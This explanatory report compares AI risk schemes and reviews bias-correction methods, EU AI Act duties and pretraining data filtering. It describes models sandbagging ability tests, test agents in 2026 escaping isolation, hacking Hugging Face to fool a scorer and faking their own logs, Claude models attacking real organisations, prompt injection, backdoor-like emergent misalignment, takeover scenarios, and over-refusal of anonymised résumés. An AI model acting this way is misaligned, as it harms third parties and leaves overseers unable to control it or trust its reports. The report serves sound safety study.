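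Tests and off switches are harder to trust when an AI system resists them. Biased systems can stay in use for years, but it is people who keep them running, as when British police forces lobbied for a face recognition system they knew to be biased. Misuse can also be hard to stop, because a company cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it. In a loss of control, the model itself evades oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that in some experiments they scored lower on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A developer facing such a model needs protections that still work if its good behaviour in tests is misleading.

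### How published schemes sort the risks

Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks partly by who has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person differs from defending against a hostile AI. They describe four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
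- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

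The four areas call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues want to prevent misuse by blocking access to dangerous abilities. To address misalignment, they combine better training with security measures that treat the AI like an employee who might betray the company. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, can handle most mistakes. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which no developer can create alone.

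This scheme counts bias against minority groups as misalignment because it uses "knowingly" very broadly. The word covers any cause that lies within the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict, even if it can't put that cause into words. A loan model that marks down minority applicants meets this description, although it has no goals beyond its next prediction.

Shah and colleagues also argue that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, at least for specific inputs. Much of the bias in the earlier examples can't be found that way. In Kentucky, for instance, the racial gap in bail decisions came partly from how judges in different counties used risk scores. But Shah and colleagues designed their approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, not mainly for everyday discrimination.

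Their definition of misuse also has a gap, because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. It would exclude a government that builds its own system to hunt dissidents, even though a person clearly intends the harm.

The International AI Safety Report instead divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Its 2025 edition placed bias among the malfunctions, alongside loss of control. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, along with privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and rigorous analysis can be especially valuable. They also wanted to complement other assessments, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel.

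Neither reason implies that bias is minor or solved. The first reason also applies to bias in language models, whose hiring preferences have changed direction within a few years.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, take a third approach. The March 2026 version of their database contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, which they sort once by the type of harm and once by its cause. The causal scheme records:

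- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the harm.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the harm arises before or after deployment.

Among the risks that could be classified this way, the documents attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. They described 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. The rest were mixed or unclear. These figures reflect which risks people writing about AI chose to list, so they don't measure how often the harms happen or how bad they are.

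Voice-cloning fraud is easy to classify under this scheme as human, intentional and post-deployment. Bias is harder to classify because an engineer's poor choice of training target is a human cause before deployment, while the unfair scores it produces could count as an AI cause afterwards. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to either humans or AI oversimplifies cases where the two interact. They also haven't tested whether outside users would classify new risks consistently.

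Their definition of intent applies to AI systems as well as people. Harm caused by a fraudster and harm caused by an AI that deliberately deceives its developer would both count as intentional, and would differ only in whether a human or an AI caused them. A test meant to guide remedies needs to establish whether a person wants the harm.

| Scheme | Algorithmic bias | Deliberate misuse | Loss of control |
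|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction (2025 edition only) | Malicious use | Malfunction |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment, or a structural risk if gradual |
| Slattery and colleagues, by type of harm | Discrimination and toxicity | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

All three schemes keep misuse separate. They differ on whether bias belongs with loss of control, because both can begin with a badly chosen target. A model trained to score well on tests may learn to cheat, much as the hospital algorithm learned to predict costs. But the cost predictor will not work around its developer's attempts to correct it.

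### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They got around both restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

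*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on site for six days.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon learned to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the automatic scorer would also check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

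The attack was not misuse, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into test programs, not to carry out this attack. The agents recognised the difference in some of their written reasoning, and one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

It is less clear whether the agents' evasion made them hard to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the affected software in early July after an outage, and agents had set up a new message board by 8 July. Agents faked parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans"; they were mostly trying to deceive the scorer.

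Human mistakes also delayed the response. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand its significance. A security alert on 19 July led the company to begin shutting down the test runs.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, fairly describes the models as having hacked their way out. The incident does not meet Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control and began securing its systems. On the looser definition, the company lost control for at least 11 days. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that agents could not yet operate independently for long enough for a loss of control. An attack lasting several days and involving hundreds of agents suggests that this judgement quickly became outdated.

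The evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's network, and had to let OpenAI remove confidential information from their report. They say that any removal important to their conclusions was noted.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. By September the company had found a fourth case. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, traces all four to an outside testing partner, which had accidentally left the models connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation.

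Claude was therefore doing the kind of hacking it had been asked to do, but against the wrong targets. If it had had no way of knowing this, the break-ins would count as mistakes under Shah and colleagues' scheme. But Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment. Applying the three questions gives a mixed result, and the remedies are mixed too. Configuring the hacking test correctly would have prevented the break-ins, but a model that ignores signs of real harm also needs better training.

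In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, by contrast, people had chosen the targets, so closing their accounts was a useful response, though it would not have helped against OpenAI's test agents.

### When the categories mix

An outsider can also take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or database that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. The outsider intends harm, but the agent disobeys its operator. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counts this as misuse and notes that criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency. A remedy must protect the operator from the outsider's instructions, so screening the operator's own requests isn't enough.

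Someone could also deliberately tell an AI to escape human control, in which case misuse could lead to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people might do this out of malice, because they believe humans should have less control over AI, or because they have become attached to a system. Once the system can resist being stopped, arresting the person responsible may not help.

Emergent misalignment blurs the boundary earlier, during training. It happens when training on one narrow kind of harmful example makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should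 enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

The apparent purpose of the examples mattered. When the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something more general than how to write bad code, such as a tendency to act maliciously. In another version, the harmful answers appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

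A saboteur who plants such data is misusing the training process, while a developer who includes it by accident intends no harm. Both can end up with the same misaligned model, and both cases call for checking the data and testing the model widely. Intent still matters, because a saboteur would try to hide the data from those checks. These experiments show a model giving harmful answers, which is well short of resisting its developers.

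### Is bias "near-term" and loss of control "long-term"?

People often call bias and misuse near-term risks and loss of control a long-term one. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) make a related distinction in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, pointing out that misuse already causes considerable harm, whereas the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain "insufficiently understood". They recommend responding quickly to harms that are frequent and spread rapidly, and testing before deployment for those that may be irreversible.

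Some critics go further and argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In March 2023, an open letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In a response, Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. On this view, warnings about future machines can also make it easier for companies to avoid responsibility for what they do now.

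Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In general, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms.

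This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, at least after reading a few headlines, but it doesn't show how governments and research funders divide limited time and money. The International AI Safety Report stopped covering bias when it narrowed its focus, which is the kind of shift the critics fear. That may do little harm if the UN panel covers bias instead.

Others reject the idea that loss of control is far off. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of one possible future in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, misaligned systems kill humanity in 2030. Some of the scenario's writers expected events to take longer. Shah and colleagues make no such forecast, but they consider it plausible that by 2030 AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range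 of non-physical tasks. They therefore concentrate on protections that developers can add quickly to today's systems.

Bias, misuse and loss of control no longer divide well into present and future harms. AI agents have already defied their operators' wishes by attacking real companies, though nobody has seen an irreversible loss of control. Criminals use AI to clone voices today, but nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with its help. Bias could do more harm than it does now if organisations hand more decisions to a few widely used models.

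The categories are easier to tell apart by their remedies, although some measures help with more than one. Stein points out that an agent without tools for acting on the world can still deceive its user but cannot delete a database or send money, whether the cause is a criminal, a mistake or misalignment. Restricting those tools is becoming harder as people put agents to work. Those tools rose from 27% of agents' tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

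Most remedies are more specific. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated its test agents more strictly, restricted their internet access and increased its monitoring of their reasoning. These measures would not help a patient when a cost prediction understates their illness, or a mother who hears her daughter's cloned voice on the phone.

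## Which design methods reduce bias, and how well do they work?

Developers can try to remove the cause of a bias or adjust the system's output. Predicting illness as well as cost addressed the cause and made the hospital algorithm fairer. The hospital could instead have kept the cost predictions and lowered the cutoff for Black patients. More Black patients would have joined the programme, but the algorithm would still have picked those with the highest predicted costs rather than the sickest.

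| Method | What it changes | Does it remove a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Better target | What the model predicts | Yes, if the old target was at fault |
| More data | Who appears in the training data | Yes, if a group was missing |
| Reweighing | How much each past case counts | No, it offsets prejudice in the records |
| Fairness penalty | What training rewards | No |
| Group cutoffs | The final decision | No |
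| Removing names | What the model sees | Partly, since other clues remain |
| Instructions | The prompt | No |
| Internal editing | Signals inside the model | Partly, if it finds the right signals |

### Before training

Better targets and extra data don't help much when the records contain prejudiced decisions, as the made-up lender's did. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) proposed ways to correct such records before training.

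They first tested the effect of deleting the sensitive trait. Using US census data, they trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It predicted a high income for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Without sex as an input, the gap was 16.7 points. In Dutch census data, removing sex cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

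One of their remedies, reweighing, makes some past cases count for more than others. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is

weight = (share of people in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

If group and outcome were unrelated, every weight would be 1. Kamiran and Calders give an example with ten job applicants, in which employers hired two of the five women and four of the five men.

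| | People | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 | 2 |
| Men hired | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 2 |

The weighted hiring rate is 60% for both sexes. A model trained on the weighted data doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input to make a decision.

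The formula treats the entire gap as unfair, which may be wrong. In the example, all four applicants for board positions got one, including the only woman. Three women applied for jobs in education and none succeeded. In the two types of job that attracted both sexes, women did at least as well as men. Whether the overall gap is discrimination depends on why women applied for the education jobs and why nobody got one, and the weights don't account for either reason.

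In the census test, a variant that copies or drops borderline cases cut the gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right 76.3% of the time, so the correction removed about 18% of the accuracy the model had gained over that simple guess.

### During training

Developers can also build fairness into the objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

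objective = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ (lambda), the weight given to unfairness. Suppose one model has an error of 15% and a gap of 16 points, and another has an error of 17% and a gap of 3 points. If λ is 0.1, the first model has the lower total, 16.6 against 17.3. If λ is 0.5, the second does, with 18.5 against 23. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

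Adversarial debiasing replaces a fixed measure of the gap with a second model, the adversary. For example, the main model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and the adversary learns to predict the applicant's race from that prediction. Training rewards the main model for accuracy and for making the adversary fail. If the adversary is also given data on who repaid, the method pushes towards equal error rates instead of equal approval rates. An adversary that is too simple may miss information about race that a stronger one would detect.

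Both methods need data on race or sex only during training, but the developer has to change the training process. That may not be worth the trouble, because when Kamiran and Calders compared the approaches on the census data, models trained on their corrected data did about as well as decision trees with fairness built into the learning process.

### After training

A bank that buys credit scores can't retrain the model behind them, but it can choose the cutoffs for approving loans. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to calculate a separate cutoff for each demographic group that equalises error rates at the lowest cost. They tested this on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, assuming that a lender profits from a set of borrowers if at least 82% of them avoid default.

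| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each racial group | 100% |
| Same cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who wouldn't default | 92.8% |
| Equal approval rates among both defaulters and non-defaulters | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

*Simulated results from Hardt and colleagues.*

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people when the lender used the same credit score cutoff for everyone. Equalising approval rates across groups among non-defaulters closed this gap and reduced the lender's profit by about 7%. Equalising them among defaulters too reduced profit far more, because the score predicted default less accurately for some groups, and the lender's decisions for every group could be no more accurate than those for the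 group with the worst predictions.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default in group A, but 65% and 35% in group B. Without better information, the lender can't make its decisions about group B more accurate. It can match the rates by ignoring the score for half of group A and tossing a coin instead. This gives group A the same 65% and 35%, but doesn't help anyone in group B.

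Hardt and colleagues argue that such rules at least put the cost of poor predictions on the lender, who can pay for better ones, rather than on borrowers. But when both rates were equal, non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

Separate cutoffs can also be illegal, because the decision depends openly on a person's race or sex. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, and since 1991 US law has banned employers from setting different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though men had more accidents. Kamiran and Calders rejected group cutoffs in their own work because they wanted a model that used the sensitive trait only during training.

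### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers may be able to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by training many models and picking the fairest of the accurate ones. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and half of each group is qualified. One model selects 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, while another selects 50 from each. Both can be wrong about 30 people, because they make mistakes about different applicants, but only the second would pass the four-fifths test.

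This matters in US law, where a company whose selection method disproportionately excludes a protected group can defend the method as a business necessity. The applicants can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the business as well with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative will almost always exist, and that companies should therefore have to look for one.

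A company searching for a less discriminatory model can always train one more, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes continuing only while the expected reduction in disparity is large enough to justify it. The company also needs to check its chosen model on fresh data, because a model picked for having the smallest disparity out of 1,000 probably benefited from chance on the data used to compare them.

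*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) noted that several federal and state regulators had told companies to run such searches. Federal pressure has since weakened because an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give this kind of discrimination case low priority. Applicants can still sue, as they have in the Workday case.

Another option is a model simple enough for people to inspect. Hardt and colleagues proved that statistics can't settle some questions about fairness. They compared a score that uses race directly with one that uses only wealth, which differs between races and affects repayment. The two cases can produce identical figures for scores, outcomes and race, so no test of those figures can tell them apart, but a person who can read the model can. If a scorecard subtracts 15 points for a certain postcode, a reviewer can ask why, though they still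 have to recognise that the postcode may stand in for race. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) applies a similar idea to prejudiced training data, using features based on a readable rubric.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

An employer that uses a commercial language model usually can't retrain it or look inside it. The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate, and early tests suggested that this worked.

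Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, varying only the details that suggested race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. When the prompt contained little else, the instructions kept the gaps in interview decisions by race and sex close to zero.

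The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small's racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, instruction and context. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers cut the language about diversity from Meta's text.

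Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write a brief explanation before answering, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reading the model's explanations didn't help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either. One résumé described a long career in military IT. The model recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, judging the skills transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

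In an experiment in Japanese, telling models to ignore name and gender also had little effect. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models rate 60 résumés under 12 pairs of male and female names. The female versions scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The instruction reduced the gap by only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. The bias was small to begin with, and the researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

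They also tested software that removes names, which eliminated nearly all of the difference. That result was almost guaranteed, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Real résumés contain other clues. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who belonged to one from Georgetown or Emory. Removing names can also have side effects. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name, apparently because of its safety training or filters.

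### Fine-tuning and hidden bias

Developers can fine-tune a model to treat people equally, for instance by rewarding it for giving identical answers to applications that differ only in the name. Changes in training may also explain why GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap, at least on short prompts, in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Models that favoured Black names in that audit also tended to favour women, which suggests that the same part of the training affects both preferences.

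Fine-tuning may hide a bias without removing it. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared 30 models and found that training them to follow instructions mainly taught them to decline to answer. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied models that treated mortgage applications alike whatever race the name suggested, but whose internal signals for the two groups still differed. When the researchers put the suppressed signal back at certain points, the models reversed nearly all their decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in hiring, where internal signals that affect a model's decisions differ between groups even when the decisions don't show it.

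An internal difference harms nobody if it never affects a decision, and a model needs some knowledge of groups to understand ordinary text. But someone may accidentally cause the difference to affect decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann found that both carefully written prompts and light fine-tuning could do this, which matters to any company that adapts a model after its developer has tested it.

### Editing the model from inside

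Karvonen and Marks tried to stop models from using race and sex at all. As a language model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers fed a model invented scenarios with different names and averaged these lists for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, roughly the way in which the model's numbers shift when a person seems Black instead of white. The edit is

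v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The product v · u measures how far the list lies along the direction. If the average is 3 for one group and −1 for the other, b is 1, and the edit sets v · u to 1 for everyone. The researchers did this for race and sex at every word and in every layer of the model.

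In the four open-weight models the researchers edited, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, even with the company details that had stopped the instructions from working. The edit also reduced the bias caused by the alumni groups, although the researchers had calculated the edit from other kinds of clues. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, three models' scores fell by about 1 point or less, while the score of the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, fell by 3.7 points.

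The edit also raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted in the realistic test from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower one would add only 6 points to the average. The edit must also have made this model more lenient towards everyone, which an employer would notice.

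Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They located race signals in smaller models using university admissions, then edited the same signals in hiring decisions. This cut a Gemma model's bias score by 63% but barely helped in Llama 3.2. They concluded that developers will probably have to tailor such edits to each task. Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred better, perhaps because they used larger models or a different technique. However, Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, left out detailed job descriptions, and didn't follow a real hiring process from start to finish.

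### When a bias score falls for the wrong reason

A method can improve a model's score on a bias test without making its preferences fairer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, examined BBQ, a common test that asks multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is

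share of questions the model answers anyway × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model that answers 90% of these questions and follows the stereotype in 70% of its answers scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it answers only 45% of them but still follows the stereotype in 70% of its answers, its score falls to 0.18. Saying "unknown" more often is an improvement on these questions, but not if the model also starts to say it when the question contains the answer.

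When Li and colleagues edited the internal signals of Qwen 2.5 7B, its bias score on unanswerable questions, which didn't contain the answer, fell for all 11 kinds of bias they tested. In a separate check on 1,500 questions that did contain the answer, the edited model wrongly switched to "unknown" in 20.8% of cases. For questions about age, bias fell from 0.34 to 0.10 on the unanswerable questions but rose slightly on the answerable ones. A one-line instruction shifted this model's preferences about age more than the edit did.

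The same technique had the opposite effect on Llama 3.2 3B. The model answered about as often as before, and its preferences became less stereotyped in all six categories tested. So a company can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on its own.

### After deployment

Most bias corrections are fitted to one set of people, one task and one model, and any of these can change once a system is in use. Hardt and colleagues' cutoffs depend on how scores and defaults are distributed in each group. If a lender expands into a poorer region or a recession raises defaults, last year's cutoffs may no longer equalise the error rates. Reweighing has a similar problem because the weights come from past applicants. The people who applied for a job may also have differed from those in pymetrics's test data, which may be one reason some of the company's models failed the four-fifths test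 despite its corrections.

An employer using a language model can also rewrite the prompt or switch to a newer model in an afternoon, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that either change could reopen a gap. People can also undo a correction, as when judges in different Kentucky counties responded differently to the same risk scores.

Removing a cause of bias tends to be more robust than adjusting the output, because it doesn't depend on numbers calculated for one population. A hospital that predicts illness instead of cost has fixed that mistake for new patients too. But other biases could remain, so the hospital needs to keep checking results by group.

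### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is intended to be used on. The article doesn't prescribe a method or set a maximum gap between groups, so developers still have to choose a measure of fairness and justify their choice.

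These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime.

The amendment also made it easier to use sensitive data to find bias. European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, which auditors often need. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must restrict reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once they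 have corrected the bias. Developers of other AI systems, and organisations that use them, can also rely on the article under certain conditions.

Mondaq reports that the EU's data-protection authorities were concerned about this extension when it was proposed, and insisted that simpler AI rules must not weaken the protection of personal data. A database of applicants' ethnicity can help an auditor find discrimination, but it could also help someone discriminate, as the Dutch tax authority did with nationality. The permission took effect in July 2026, 16 months before the first of the delayed duties. During those months, companies may collect this data to look for bias, but Article 10 does not require them to do so.

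## Can dangerous abilities be kept out of a model?

Kletz wanted chemical plants to do without dangerous substances wherever possible. For a language model, the closest equivalent is to remove dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns its contents. Refusals then matter less. In an example from EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a question about bombs.

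### Filtering step by step

A pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents. Nobody can read them all, and having a large AI model read them would cost too much. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a cheaper procedure for removing knowledge related to biological weapons:

1. **Keyword screen.** The researchers had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.
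2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The developer discards those above a chosen threshold.
3. **Training.** The developer trains a new model from scratch on what is left.

Keywords alone would flag many harmless documents, because a word like "pathogen" also appears in advice on washing salad. The classifier's labelled examples therefore included ordinary biology, so that it could learn to distinguish harmless documents from dangerous ones. With the keyword screen applied first, the classifier would have to process only about 8 million documents in a dataset of 100 million. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless documents it processed, the developer would lose about 80,000 of them, compared with about a million without the screen. The classifier used less than 1%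 of the computing power needed to train the model.

### A model that never learned

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the keyword screen had flagged. For another, they used the classifier in the final stage of training, which nearly halved the share of documents removed at that stage.

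To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

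Adding the missing material back through further training also took longer with the filtered models. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the unwanted topics, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. The researchers admit that this isn't very much in absolute terms. It is about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens used to train the models originally. Finding good material may be a bigger problem for an attacker. The research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

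The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard on their own but easy with a summary of the right scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. An AI agent that can search the web could find such papers by itself.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that in such cases the user could run the same search, so the model may add little. But the model could still help a novice who doesn't understand the paper, because explaining difficult texts is one of the things language models do best. The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. It could give everyone the filtered model and give only vetted scientists a database of the missing material.

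The experiment shows that a developer can keep a body of factual knowledge out of a small model with little effect on its other abilities. It does not show that filtering would stop anyone from making a weapon. The models answered exam-style questions and had no training as chatbots, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, even unfiltered models did not clearly help novices complete the core laboratory tasks.

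### Anthropic's smaller gain

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the model knew beyond chance. Scores on the harmless tests did not fall significantly.

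That result is modest, partly because this model had little of the knowledge to begin with. By comparison, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got about 50% on the full set of biology questions. Anthropic's researchers could also have filtered more heavily, but an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, so they chose a threshold that preserved it.

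Preliminary tests may be a poor guide to choosing a classifier for this method. The most accurate one in Chen and colleagues' tests was a large model following written rules, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filter. They suspect the tests were misleading because they used AI-written documents, which differ from real web pages.

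Other companies also filter their training data, but outsiders can rarely judge how well. OpenAI said it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to EleutherAI, none of the companies that reported such filtering had described their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made.

### Why hacking is harder to remove

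In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare before-and-after comparison for a large model. Its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had become steadily better at hacking during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related material in the model's general training data and to security exercises among its practice tasks. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

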